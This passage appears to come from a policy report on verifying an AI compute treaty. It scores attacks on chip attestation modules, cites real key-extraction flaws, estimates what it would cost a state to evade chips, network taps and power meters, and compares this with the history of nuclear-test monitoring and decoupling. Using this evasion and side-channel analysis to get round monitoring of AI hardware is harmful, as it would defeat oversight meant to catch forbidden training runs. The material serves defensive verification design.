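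The smart-card table replaces the window-of-opportunity factor with the number of cards attackers need, on the assumption that they can buy cards and study them for as long as they like. It also classifies equipment that costs up to €10,000 as standard and equipment that costs over €200,000 as bespoke.

The split between the phases is useful for a treaty because a large training run needs thousands of chips, so a state may care less about the effort of breaking the first chip than about the effort of breaking each of the others. O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, makes a related point about connected devices. If every device has its own key, losing one key compromises only that device, but an attack that scales to many devices is catastrophic. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group of attack experts at an industry body for secure chips, also complains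 that people use the smart-card method "in places it was never intended to be used" because there are few accepted alternatives. People could easily misapply it to AI chips in the same way.

### One module, two attackers

Suppose every AI chip in a data centre has an attestation module that signs statements with a private key. A state that extracted the key could fake the chip's location, as Scher and Thiergart note. Now suppose a laboratory has found one way to extract the key. The attack takes an expert three months, including more than a month of access to a working module. It requires specialised equipment and some documents that the manufacturer shares only under a confidentiality agreement.

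The first column of the table scores this attack for an outside thief, using the general manual. The second scores it for a state that owns the data centre. In the third, the state also controls the company that designed the module, and the state finishes the attack within a month by having several experts work in parallel.

| Factor | Outside thief | State that owns the data centre | State that also controls the designer |
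|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 33 | 23 | 14 |
| Highest level passed | AVA_VAN.5 | AVA_VAN.4 | AVA_VAN.3 |

The module and its weakness are the same in all three columns. The module passes the top level against the thief with eight points to spare but fails it against the owner of the building, because the manual gives no points for opportunity when an attacker has unlimited access and no risk of discovery. A state has that kind of access to its own data centres, so the factor that best protects the module against a thief gives no protection against the party a treaty is meant to check.

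The same problem arises in the tables for hardware in protective boxes, such as the modules that banks use to store keys. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) allots up to nine points to opportunity, out of the 35 needed for the top band, and again gives none for unlimited access. The smart-card table avoids the problem by leaving opportunity out. If a proficient person can repeat the attack in less than a week with the same equipment, the module scores 25 on that table, which corresponds to AVA_VAN.4, the same grade as in the second column.

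Inspectors could restore some of the lost points by limiting the state's access. The manual gives the example of a site where regular patrols would notice an attacker who needed two weeks. Cameras, seals and surprise visits could do the same for an attestation module. But the module's grade would then depend on the inspections, so analysts could no longer treat chips and inspections as independent layers.

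A treaty could at least require laboratories to score modules on the assumption that the attacker owns the site. Inspectors can learn little from a certificate based on any other assumption, even a certificate at the highest level.

### Certified chips with hidden flaws

A certificate covers only the attacks that the evaluators thought of. In 2017, researchers led by a team at Masaryk University described a flaw called ROCA in a software library from Infineon, a large maker of security chips. The library generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern. Anyone with the public half of a key could work out the private half for roughly $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing, for a common key length. The flaw had been in certified products, unnoticed, since 2012 at the latest.

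A second flaw in Infineon's software went unnoticed for much longer. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab announced EUCLEAK, an attack that recovers a private key by observing the chip while it calculates a signature. The attack works because the calculation time varies slightly with the secret values. According to NinjaLab, the flaw went undetected for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. The paper, as quoted by a reader at Schneier on Security (2024), gives these levels as AVA_VAN.4 for one group of chips and AVA_VAN.5 for the rest.

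The attacker needs the device in hand, which would be no obstacle to a state that owned it. Roche's equipment cost about €11,000, according to Candid.Technology's *Yubikey security keys found vulnerable to side-channel attacks*. The flaw also affected Infineon's trusted platform modules, chips that many computers use to attest which software they have started. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some products certified by Germany's security agency had to be recertified with updated software.

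If the 80 evaluations each had the same, independent chance of finding the flaw, that chance was probably below 4%, by the same calculation as for a run of red-team trials. But the evaluations were probably not independent. According to ENISA, a laboratory testing a product built on a certified chip commonly relies on the chip's earlier certificate instead of repeating the work. Many of the 80 may therefore have missed the flaw because the first evaluators did.

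Evaluators also have little time. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip at the top level, and one to three for a product built on a certified chip. At those rates, 80 evaluations would take 7 to 20 person-years, spread over every kind of attack. A state could put that much work into a single chip in a year.

The manual also excludes attacks that exploit a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm rather than in a product's implementation of it. A module could pass at AVA_VAN.5 while using a signature scheme as weak as HAWK's smallest version turned out to be, so inspectors would have to assess the algorithm separately.

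Two flaws from one manufacturer don't show how often certificates are wrong. To find that out, someone would have to follow every product certified at a given level and count how many later proved easier to attack than the grade allowed. That count would link each grade to an estimated probability of a break. Until then, a grade is most useful for ranking similar products and rejecting weak ones.

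### What it costs to evade a layer

The second measure is the cost to evade, which is the least a cheater must spend to defeat a layer without being caught. Unlike attack-potential points, it has a unit, so analysts can add costs and compare them with a state's budget.

The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed a measure of this kind for software in the early 2000s. He argued that the strength of a program is the cost of breaking it, and that a market could reveal that cost. The owner offers a reward for a new flaw and keeps raising it until someone claims it. If skilled people have looked and nobody has claimed a $100,000 reward, finding a flaw probably costs them more than that. Once someone claims the reward, the owner knows the cost was no higher than the reward.

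Many companies now pay such rewards, called bug bounties. In October 2025 Apple raised its top reward to $2 million, for a chain of flaws as powerful as those used by commercial spyware. A bounty for a verification layer would have to pay for a complete evasion, not just one flaw. It would still miss anything known only to the inspected state, whose engineers aren't free to sell what they know. A reward may also go unclaimed only because nobody tried to earn it.

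The effort needed to defeat a layer is informative only when compared with what an attacker can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report on preventing the theft of AI models, provides a scale for this comparison. It divides attackers into five classes by the operations they can carry out.

| RAND class | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
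| Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| Professionals seeking easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| Criminal syndicates | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| Leading state agencies, routine operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| Leading state agencies, top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

A state hiding a forbidden training run would be in the last class, and unlike the thieves RAND considers, it would own the building where the run takes place. A layer that costs $5 million to evade would stop any criminal syndicate on this scale but not a state that cared about the result.

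### When costs add up

If a cheater has to defeat each layer separately, the costs add. Suppose defeating chip attestation costs $50 million, network taps $30 million and inspections $40 million, so the cheater has to spend $120 million to defeat all three.

Now suppose that the chips and the taps use the same signature scheme, and that finding a flaw in it costs $20 million. The cheater can use that flaw to defeat both layers, then spend $40 million on the inspections, for a total of $60 million. If a senior inspector with access to all three layers would take a $5 million bribe, the total falls to $5 million. The cost of evading several layers is therefore the cost of the cheapest combination of attacks that defeats them all. Adding a fourth layer that relies on the same inspector would leave the cost at $5 million, just as extra layers barely help against a common-cause failure.

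Even without such shortcuts, extra layers help less on this measure than they seem to when analysts multiply probabilities. Suppose three independent layers each miss half of violations and each cost $40 million to evade. Together they miss only one violation in eight, but evading all three costs $120 million, which may not matter to a state with a billion dollars to spend.

### From cost to probability

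To turn a cost into a probability, an analyst needs a second estimate, of how much the state would be willing to spend. Call that amount B and the cost to evade C. The state fails if it won't spend enough, so the chance that the layers hold is

P(B < C).

Suppose an analyst gives B a lognormal distribution with a median of $100 million and a 90% chance of lying between $10 million and $1 billion. The middle column of the table gives the result for the three costs above and for a cost of $1 billion. The last column gives the results when the whole distribution is multiplied by ten.

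| Cost to evade all layers | Chance the layers hold, median budget $100 million | Chance the layers hold, median budget $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 2% | Under 1% |
| $60 million | 36% | 2% |
| $120 million | 55% | 6% |
| $1 billion | 95% | 50% |

Even if engineers knew exactly how much effort it takes to defeat each of the three layers, the answer could be 55% or 6%, depending on how badly the state's leaders want the forbidden model. Judging that is a job for intelligence analysts. It still helps to separate the two questions, because each group can then answer the one it understands.

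The 55% is the chance that the layers either deter the state or catch it, rather than strictly a detection probability. If a state knows how much effort evasion takes and is unwilling to make it, it will probably not cheat at all. If it does cheat, the selection effect applies, and its chance of being caught may be far below 55%.

The cost also helps deter a state that isn't sure of success. If the state has to spend C whether or not inspectors catch it, the deterrence threshold falls from G / (G + L) to (G − C) / (G + L). When the gain G and the loss L are each $1 billion, a cost of $120 million lowers the threshold from 50% to 44%.

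### Limiting what a cheater can do

Inspectors could also accept that a state may evade a layer and try to limit what it gains. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) works out how this might be done for network taps. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit group that studies risks from AI.)

Taps can check only the data that passes through them. A state could hide devices in its servers to send data around the taps through side channels, such as radio, power cables or ultrasound in the cooling water. Some side channels are fast. In published experiments, ordinary memory chips transmitted 300,000 bits a second by radio at close range, and ultrasound carried 17 million bits a second through six centimetres of steel.

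Blocking such channels completely would be very expensive. MIRI instead proposes to hold them to a few thousand bits a second, using a law of information theory called the Shannon–Hartley theorem. The highest rate at which a channel can carry data is

R = W log₂(1 + S/N),

where W is the width of the band of frequencies and S/N is the strength of the signal divided by the strength of the noise. Inspectors can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and filters, and strengthen the noise with jammers. To hold a radio channel one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits a second, they need noise about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. The best shielded enclosures weaken radio signals ten-billion-fold, but enclosures for AI servers need openings for air, water and cables. MIRI's design therefore combines cheaper enclosures with jammers and with sensors that listen for hidden signals.

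At 5,000 bits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. Chips in separate enclosures also couldn't train a model together in the usual way, because they would have to exchange data much faster than that. Without jamming, the power cables of one group of eight server racks might carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits a second, enough to copy the same model in 1.5 to 10 days.

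Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar limit on ordinary cables. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast connections within the group but only slow ones to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions in text, but it couldn't efficiently join a large training run.

MIRI estimates that the parts for its design would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate excludes the cost of guards and inspections. Taking apart a random sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware each time.

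The limit is less absolute than the formula makes it look, because S, the strongest signal the state can send without inspectors noticing, depends on how good the sensors and inspections are. Calculating the limit therefore still requires estimating a detection probability. MIRI is unsure whether even destructive inspections would find the best-hidden devices, and it recommends that governments build a prototype and have a red team attack it.

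The limit also has to cover the whole building. If 100 enclosures each leaked 5,000 bits a second, and each sent a different piece of the model, the state could copy it in 13 days. One enclosure leaking at that rate would be too slow to smuggle out a large model, but it could send about 600 characters of text a second, which is enough to leak everything the model wrote about a weapon design.

Even so, a limit of this kind can be easier to defend than a detection probability. Inspectors can measure how much an enclosure weakens a signal without having to guess what the state would do. A government may also find it easier to decide whether it can tolerate a leak of 5,000 bits a second than whether it can tolerate a 20% chance of missing a leak of unknown size.

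### Can a state simply pay?

Cost may be a poor measure of a layer's strength because a state can outspend any plausible figure. At MIRI's price of $4 million for a rack of 72 chips, a data centre with 100,000 chips contains about $5.6 billion of hardware. Evading all three layers in the example would add only about 2% to that cost.

Both ENISA and the Joint Interpretation Library warn that attackers' tools keep getting cheaper and that the tables need regular revision. O'Donoghue says AI agents raise a new question about how to score the time an attack takes. If AI could supply the expertise in the attestation example, the score in the third column would fall from 14 to 8, and the module would fail at every level.

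Suppose a laboratory finds that an AI model with its safeguards off can break into a simulated company network for $200 when nobody is defending it. That price applies to an attacker with an unlimited window of opportunity, so it would understate the cost of attacking a network that inspectors were watching. But any earlier estimate based on a team of human experts would be far too high.

A state can supply money more easily than anything else, which partly answers the first objection. People are harder to supply because each of them might talk. At the 0.5% chance per person in the whistleblower example, an operation with 1,000 people has a 99% chance of producing at least one report. Careful vetting might cut the chance per person to 0.05%, which would lower the chance of at least one report to 39%. Inspectors should therefore ask red teams to record how many people an evasion needs as well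 as what it costs. AI weakens this defence too if it lets a state replace most of those people.

It can also be hard to speed up an attack by spending more money. The manual gives the example of a key that changes every week, which makes a two-week attack useless. Inspectors could change the keys in attestation modules in the same way. A state could then get around this only if it could pay for a faster attack or found a flaw that exposed every new key.

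The effort needed to defeat some layers grows with the size of the violation. Disguising a training run from a power meter wastes computing for as long as the run lasts, whereas a state that has found a flaw in a signature scheme can use it on every chip with almost no further effort. In the simulated test of whole-building meters, the best disguise required 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result. For a run that would otherwise occupy $1 billion worth of chips, the state would need roughly another $0.9 billion to $2.7 billion worth to finish in the same time. A bigger budget doesn't make this overhead negligible, because a more ambitious run wastes more computing.

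Falling prices are a reason to date every estimate and repeat the measurement often. At $200 an attempt, inspectors could use the same model to attack their own network a hundred times for $20,000 before relying on it. A standing bounty would keep the estimate current between tests. If someone claimed it, inspectors would learn that the cost had fallen below the reward, though a state might have discovered this first.

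## How well did early estimates of nuclear-test monitoring hold up?

In 1958, scientists estimated how well seismometers could detect violations of a nuclear test ban, although they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. Seismologists have since recorded enough earthquakes and explosions to check those estimates, but nobody can yet check similar estimates for an AI verification layer.

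### How seismometers find an explosion

Explosions and earthquakes send out several kinds of waves. P-waves, the fastest, push and pull rock in the direction they travel, as sound does with air. S-waves shake rock from side to side and travel about 60% as fast. Surface waves spread along the ground.

To detect an event, a station has to pick out the event's waves from the background noise. Analysts then work out which signals at different stations came from the same event, and use the arrival times, normally from at least three stations, to calculate its location, time and depth. The US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) therefore defines a network's detection threshold as the magnitude at which an event has a 90% chance of being detected by enough stations to locate it.

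An increase of one unit in magnitude means that the waves are ten times as large. To convert magnitude m into an explosion's yield Y, seismologists use a formula fitted to past tests:

m = A + B log₁₀ Y

where Y is in kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). B is about 0.75 for explosions at the usual depths. A is 4.45 for the former Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan but 4.05 for Nevada, where P-waves weaken more on their way out. A magnitude of 4 therefore means about 0.25 kilotons in Kazakhstan and 0.86 in Nevada.

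Identifying a nuclear test is harder than detecting one, because about 7,000 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4. A network that treated every detection as a possible test would have raised too many false alarms to be useful. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, an early US government estimate, gave a 90 to 100% chance of detecting an underground blast of 10 kilotons or more, but no way of identifying it as nuclear.

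In 1958 the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, it should first move downwards at some of them.

### The estimates of 1958 and 1959

Scientists from East and West met in Geneva in July and August 1958 for the Conference of Experts. The only underground nuclear explosion they had to draw on was Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton American test from the previous year. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how little they could learn from it. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no station more than 400 km away had detected Rainier. It then raised the figure to 3,700 km because of a recording in Alaska, but that recording contained many other wiggles of the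 same size that day.

American advisers wanted to identify 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more, and calculated that this would take about 650 stations. Soviet delegates proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British plan for ten ships and 160 to 170 land posts, each post with about ten seismometers. The plan's designer expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes as large as a five-kiloton explosion, leaving 20 to 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to visit.

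That estimate lasted less than five months. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that data from the new Hardtack II tests in Nevada had raised the threshold from 5 kilotons to about 20. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that probably 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year were indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton blast. Only two of the new explosions had produced enough data to evaluate the system. When US officials discussed the results, one of their scientists warned that further tests could raise or lower the estimates, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

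Soviet and American scientists argued over the same data at the end of 1959. Barth (1998) found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that their positions matched their nationalities exactly. The Americans fitted the line m = 3.65 + log Y, while the Soviet scientists left out readings they considered unreliable and got m = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

The American and Soviet lines differ by 0.55 magnitude units for a one-kiloton explosion. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each unit down in magnitude, so this difference changes the number of possible false alarms by a factor of about 3.5. The Americans estimated 25,000 possible false alarms a year. The Soviet scientists first estimated 7,400, almost exactly what the difference between the lines implies, and then 3,000. Later formulas put a one-kiloton explosion at about magnitude 3.9 to 4.05 in Nevada, between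 the two lines, and at 4.45 in eastern Kazakhstan, above both.

The table compares Romney's estimates with later findings, as Richards and Zavales report them.

| Quantity | Estimate in 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a dense global network reliably detects | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of an explosion of magnitude 4.75 | 19 kilotons | 10 in Nevada, 2.5 in eastern Kazakhstan |
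| Earthquakes a year in the USSR and China indistinguishable from a five-kiloton blast | 100 to 500 | About zero |

All the errors made monitoring look harder than it was, and they compounded. Romney overestimated the number of earthquakes at each magnitude, and also underestimated the size of the earthquake that a given explosion would resemble. Smaller earthquakes are more common, so this further inflated the number that could be mistaken for an explosion.

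The 1958 estimate was therefore closer to the truth than the correction, though partly by luck. The conference had overestimated Rainier's magnitude, and the first-movement test proved very unreliable because noise often hides which way the ground moves first. Monitoring eventually worked because seismologists found a better test. In 1963 a study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions found that most of the earthquakes produced surface waves 5 to 10 times as large as any from explosions with similar short-period waves. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

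### Muffling an explosion

A normal test explosion is tamped: rock closely surrounds the device, and much of the energy melts and crushes that rock. In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation presented a theory that detonating the device in a large enough cavity would prevent this. The energy would mostly raise the pressure of the gas inside, and the seismic waves would be up to 300 times smaller, so a 300-kiloton explosion could look like a one-kiloton one. Seismologists call this decoupling, and the reduction is the decoupling factor. Soviet scientists replied that a cavity might even strengthen the signal, while an American panel thought a factor of ten was more likely.

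The British delegation reported that small TNT explosions in cavities in the summer of 1959 seemed to support the theory. Project Cowboy, an American series of chemical explosions in salt around 1960, also supported it but gave factors below 300. Murphey (1960), in *Particle Motions Near Explosions in Halite*, extrapolated from measurements close to such explosions and got factors of 40 to 100 for distant stations.

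Cowboy used chemical explosives, so it may have understated how well a cheater could muffle a nuclear test. According to the simulations in *Seismic decoupling with chemical and nuclear explosions in salt*, a cavity of the same relative size can be about four times less effective at muffling a chemical explosion than a nuclear one.

The first nuclear test of the theory, called Sterling, took place in 1966. The United States set off a 0.38-kiloton device in a cavity left by its earlier 5.3-kiloton explosion in a Mississippi salt dome. Calculations just beforehand predicted a decoupling factor of about 125. The measured factor was 72 ± 8, enough to lower the seismic magnitude by almost 1.9 units.

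Ten years later, the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons at Azgir, in Kazakhstan, in a salt cavity large enough to fully muffle only about 3 kilotons. According to the National Research Council, computer models adjusted to match the Sterling test give a 50- to 65-fold reduction in the seismic signal at Azgir, but distant stations measured only a 12- to 15-fold reduction. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion, and news reports at the time identified it as a muffled nuclear test.

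These two explosions provide most of the direct evidence, and analysts still disagree about how large the factor can be. The simulations suggest a larger cavity might give a factor near 200, but a reanalysis of Sterling concluded that enlarging its cavity would not have raised the factor above about 70. Nobody has tried a fully muffled nuclear explosion in hard rock, which is far more common than thick salt. The council suggests assuming a maximum factor of 40 in hard rock, and thinks a cautious cheater would count on only 10 to 20.

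A cheater would also have to dig the cavity secretly. Fully muffling a one-kiloton explosion in salt at a depth of one kilometre takes a cavity about 50 metres across. In 1962 American researchers planned a much smaller one, for a 100-ton explosion, which they expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting construction, even though they had no need to hide the work.

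Muffling also works less well at high frequencies. For a ten-kiloton explosion, the calculated muffling factor falls from about 70 at low frequencies to 15 at around ten cycles a second. Seismometers within about 1,600 km can often record those higher frequencies, so as governments installed more of them, the same cavity became less useful to a cheater. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) considered the whole monitoring system and concluded that a state couldn't reliably hide a muffled explosion larger than one or two kilotons.

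### Measuring instead of guessing

Some of the most useful experiments were explosions whose size and location seismologists already knew. One was Gnome, a three-kiloton nuclear test that the United States conducted in a New Mexico salt deposit in December 1961. Researchers had expected salt to produce weaker seismic signals than Nevada's volcanic rock, but Gnome's signals were larger than those from an earlier five-kiloton test in Nevada. This suggested that tests in salt would be easier to detect than expected.

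The calculation placed the Gnome explosion at a depth of about 130 km instead of 350 metres, because nobody had allowed for seismic waves travelling through the crust at different speeds in different regions. Analysts would have dismissed the explosion as an earthquake. A single explosion with a known position was enough to expose this error, and seismologists could then correct for it.

The United States also helped equip about 125 stations around the world with standard instruments, and government funding for seismology rose more than thirtyfold. Each earthquake these stations recorded helped seismologists learn how seismic waves travel and what ordinary earthquakes look like.

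Even so, distant stations missed some tests. The Soviet Union carried out 340 underground nuclear tests at its site in eastern Kazakhstan between 1961 and 1989, and Western seismologists documented most of them at the time. When archives of recordings from nearer stations opened after the Soviet collapse, seismologists found another 26 explosions, most of them below a kiloton. Researchers can rarely count a monitoring system's misses this way. The 26 were missing from the public record, so American intelligence may have missed fewer.

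The Group of Scientific Experts, an international body, spent two decades developing and testing a shared monitoring system before there was a comprehensive treaty. Its third large trial, designed for about 50 main stations, began in January 1995. Over five years, the trial network and its successor listed about 100,000 events. Analysts therefore had years of practice combining signals and publishing results by the time the treaty's own data centre took over in 2000.

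The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force, but its International Monitoring System is already running. The system has seismometers, stations that detect sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and stations that sample the air for radioactive material.

Researchers can use ordinary earthquakes to measure how sensitive these stations are. NORSAR's *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (2009) did this with ten years of recorded events. If a magnitude 4 earthquake produces a signal ten times as strong as the minimum a station can detect, the station should be able to detect a magnitude 3 earthquake from the same area. Repeating the calculation for many earthquakes gives a threshold for each station and region without the need to stage a test.

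Forecasts based on such measurements have held up much better than those of 1959. The system's designers informally aimed to monitor explosions down to about one kiloton. In 2002 the National Academy of Sciences calculated that the finished network would detect tamped explosions of 30 to 60 tons in hard rock across most of Europe, Asia and North Africa. In 2007, when 38 of the 50 main stations were sending data, the measured threshold for those regions was magnitude 3.4, or 90 to 220 tons depending on the geology. The worldwide threshold was magnitude 3.8, or 220 to 560 tons. The National Research Council expected the remaining stations to lower the threshold by 0.1 or 0.2 magnitude units in Asia and much of Africa, which would bring it close to the 2002 calculation.

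### North Korea's tests

North Korea carried out six announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the system detected them all. The first was the smallest, at about magnitude 4.1. Formulas for regions where seismic waves travel well, such as North Korea, give that test a yield below half a kiloton, so the system did better than its informal goal. For the January 2016 test, 27 main stations contributed to the first automatic detection.

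Six detections in six trials would normally support a lower bound of only 61% on the detection probability, but the probability of detecting a repeat of the smallest test is surely much higher. That test was 0.7 magnitude units above the regional threshold, so its waves were about five times as large as the network needed, and seismologists had measured the threshold using thousands of other events. A well-tested physical model can therefore justify more confidence than the number of successful trials alone.

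The model doesn't justify the same confidence about detecting concealed tests. North Korea announced its tests and used one known site, so its record provides little evidence about how likely monitors are to detect a small, muffled explosion at an unexpected location.

### The events of 22 June 2020

In February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. Thomas DiNanno, a senior official, said China had used decoupling to hide it (NDTV). Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles away had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). China denied carrying out a test (Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear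 test* (2026)).

On 6 February, Robert Floyd, head of the treaty organisation that runs the monitoring system, said that the system had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the day of the alleged test (quoted in JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, 2026). On 17 February he added that it had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). He said the system can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions from about 500 tonnes upwards. These two were far below that level, so these data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

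The statements are consistent because stations can detect an event that analysts can't identify. The coordinates in the second statement are about 60 km apart, so a single explosion probably didn't cause both events, although weak signals give only rough locations. One of the two could still have been an explosion.

If it was, its estimated yield depends almost entirely on how well China muffled it. The table shows the yields that the academy's two magnitude–yield formulas for hard rock give for a magnitude of 2.75.

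| Decoupling factor | Yield for magnitude 2.75 |
|---|---|
| 1 (tamped) | 5 to 22 tons |
| 10 | 120 to 220 tons |
| 40 (the suggested maximum for hard rock) | 740 to 890 tons |
| 70 (measured only in salt) | About 1,600 tons |

Lop Nur has no thick salt deposits, according to the National Research Council, so the last row is unlikely to apply. The other rows still range from 5 tons to nearly 900.

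An earthquake could also have been the cause. More than 100,000 earthquakes a year probably reach magnitude 2.75 worldwide, and many parts of China are seismically active. The treaty organisation would have issued much the same statement after a natural event or a small explosion, so it is hardly evidence either way. Yeaw's confidence may rest on unpublished US intelligence.

Careful study can sometimes settle such cases. Seismologists needed several months to establish that an event of about magnitude 2.5 near Russia's Arctic test site in December 1992 was an earthquake. But in September 1999, shortly before the US Senate voted on the treaty, the CIA could not reach a firm conclusion about two possible explosions at the same site (FAS 2000). An inspection team could look for radioactive gas or traces of a tunnel, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and nine more states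 must ratify it first.

A claimed explosion can also go undetected. India said it conducted two small nuclear tests on 13 May 1998, but regional stations that had recorded large signals from its test two days earlier detected neither. Any signals must have been at least 500 times weaker than those from the earlier test, so the claimed tests were either extremely small or never happened.

### What could AI inspectors use instead of earthquakes?

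For power monitoring, the closest equivalent to earthquakes would be the everyday jobs that data centres run. If operators recorded what each job was and shared the meter readings, developers would soon have thousands of labelled examples from real buildings. They could also use NORSAR's method. Suppose a training run using half the chips in a building produces a signal 20 times as strong as the detector needs. If the signal shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, the detector should just be able to find a run using 2.5% of the chips.

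Governments could also arrange the equivalent of calibration explosions, with each side carrying out training runs of agreed sizes in its own data centres while the other side's instruments recorded them. To test searches for hidden data centres, organisers could remove some known commercial sites from a list and count how many a search team found from satellite images and electricity records. Whistleblowing is much harder to test this way, because employees who leak an ordinary company secret don't face the same risks as those who expose a secret state project.

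Calibration for AI would also go out of date faster, because chips and training methods change every few years, while the Earth's crust is almost the same as it was in 1958. Results from one setting may not apply in another, even when the technology hasn't changed. The Gnome nuclear test showed this for rock, and Kimpson's attempt to reuse another team's power detector suggested the same for AI. Developers would need new recordings for each generation of hardware and for several kinds of data centre.

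AI inspectors would also learn little about evasion from ordinary jobs, because nobody running them is trying to hide. Seismologists have recorded hundreds of thousands of earthquakes, yet their knowledge of muffled nuclear explosions comes mainly from Sterling and Azgir. AI inspectors could learn more about evasion than seismologists did, because staging a disguised training run costs far less than setting off a nuclear explosion in a cavity. They should vary the size of the staged runs as well as the disguise, since models that fitted Sterling failed for an explosion more than 20 times as large.

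The 1959 estimates were too pessimistic, but their errors were mainly about the Earth, which doesn't change in response to monitoring. When early tests of machine-learning defences were wrong, they were usually too optimistic, because attackers found methods that the developers had not tried. The nuclear-test history therefore doesn't show that early estimates are usually too pessimistic.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) recommends that states begin joint technical tests before their treaty positions harden, and cites the Group of Scientific Experts as evidence that this can work. He points out that AI verification can't wait two decades. He proposes short cycles that governments can revise, perhaps starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises, to measure what each system detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

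## How are detection estimates contested when treaties are ratified?

Early in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests but disagreed about how many inspections to allow. Nikita Khrushchev had written to President Kennedy in December 1962 that Moscow would drop its absolute opposition to inspections but would allow only two or three a year, according to the Arms Control Association. Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later in 1963 left out underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

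The number of inspections the United States asked for was originally based on seismology. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963), the chief American negotiator, explains that the United States had wanted one inspection for every five seismic events that instruments couldn't identify. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 such events a year on Soviet territory, while American scientists thought there were many more, so the United States asked for between 12 and 20 inspections. Better instruments later let Dean lower the request to between eight and ten. By February the official figure was seven, and Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology* that the government had considered five or six.

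Seismology does not require a ratio of one inspection for every five unidentified events. If inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test when they visited one, that ratio would give them a 20% chance of catching a single secret test. With 60 unidentified events a year, seven inspections would give a 12% chance and three would give 5%. If five of the 60 events were secret tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 47% with seven inspections and 23% with three. Seismologists could improve these odds by picking out the most suspicious events, but they couldn't say whether a 23% chance was enough to deter Khrushchev.

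Dean argued against a small quota because he expected inspectors always to hold the last visit in reserve and any use of the one before it to start a long debate. A quota of two or three would therefore allow only one in practice. The Soviet negotiator replied that no inspections were necessary. Moscow had earlier complained that the West wanted inspections only as a way to send in "NATO spies", according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

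Wiesner searched the earthquake records for a way around the impasse. About three quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kuriles alone, which he thought would deter cheating about as well as five inspections usable anywhere in the country. The two governments never agreed on the number of inspections. Within a few years seismologists had learned to identify most of the doubtful events, so even three inspections would have covered a growing share of the rest.

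### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

U.S. administrations in the 1970s asked whether verification was "adequate". The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper written for a mock Senate hearing, defines adequacy as the level of verification that makes timely discovery likely enough to deter a significant violation. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced this with a stricter test, "effective" verification, and put more emphasis on inspections inside the other country.

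Under the usual definition, given by Paul Nitze, an arms negotiator under Reagan, verification is "effective" if the United States can detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. James Baker, secretary of state under the first President Bush, added that monitoring should also reveal patterns of small violations that pose no immediate danger. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* calls the combined definition the closest thing to an official American standard.

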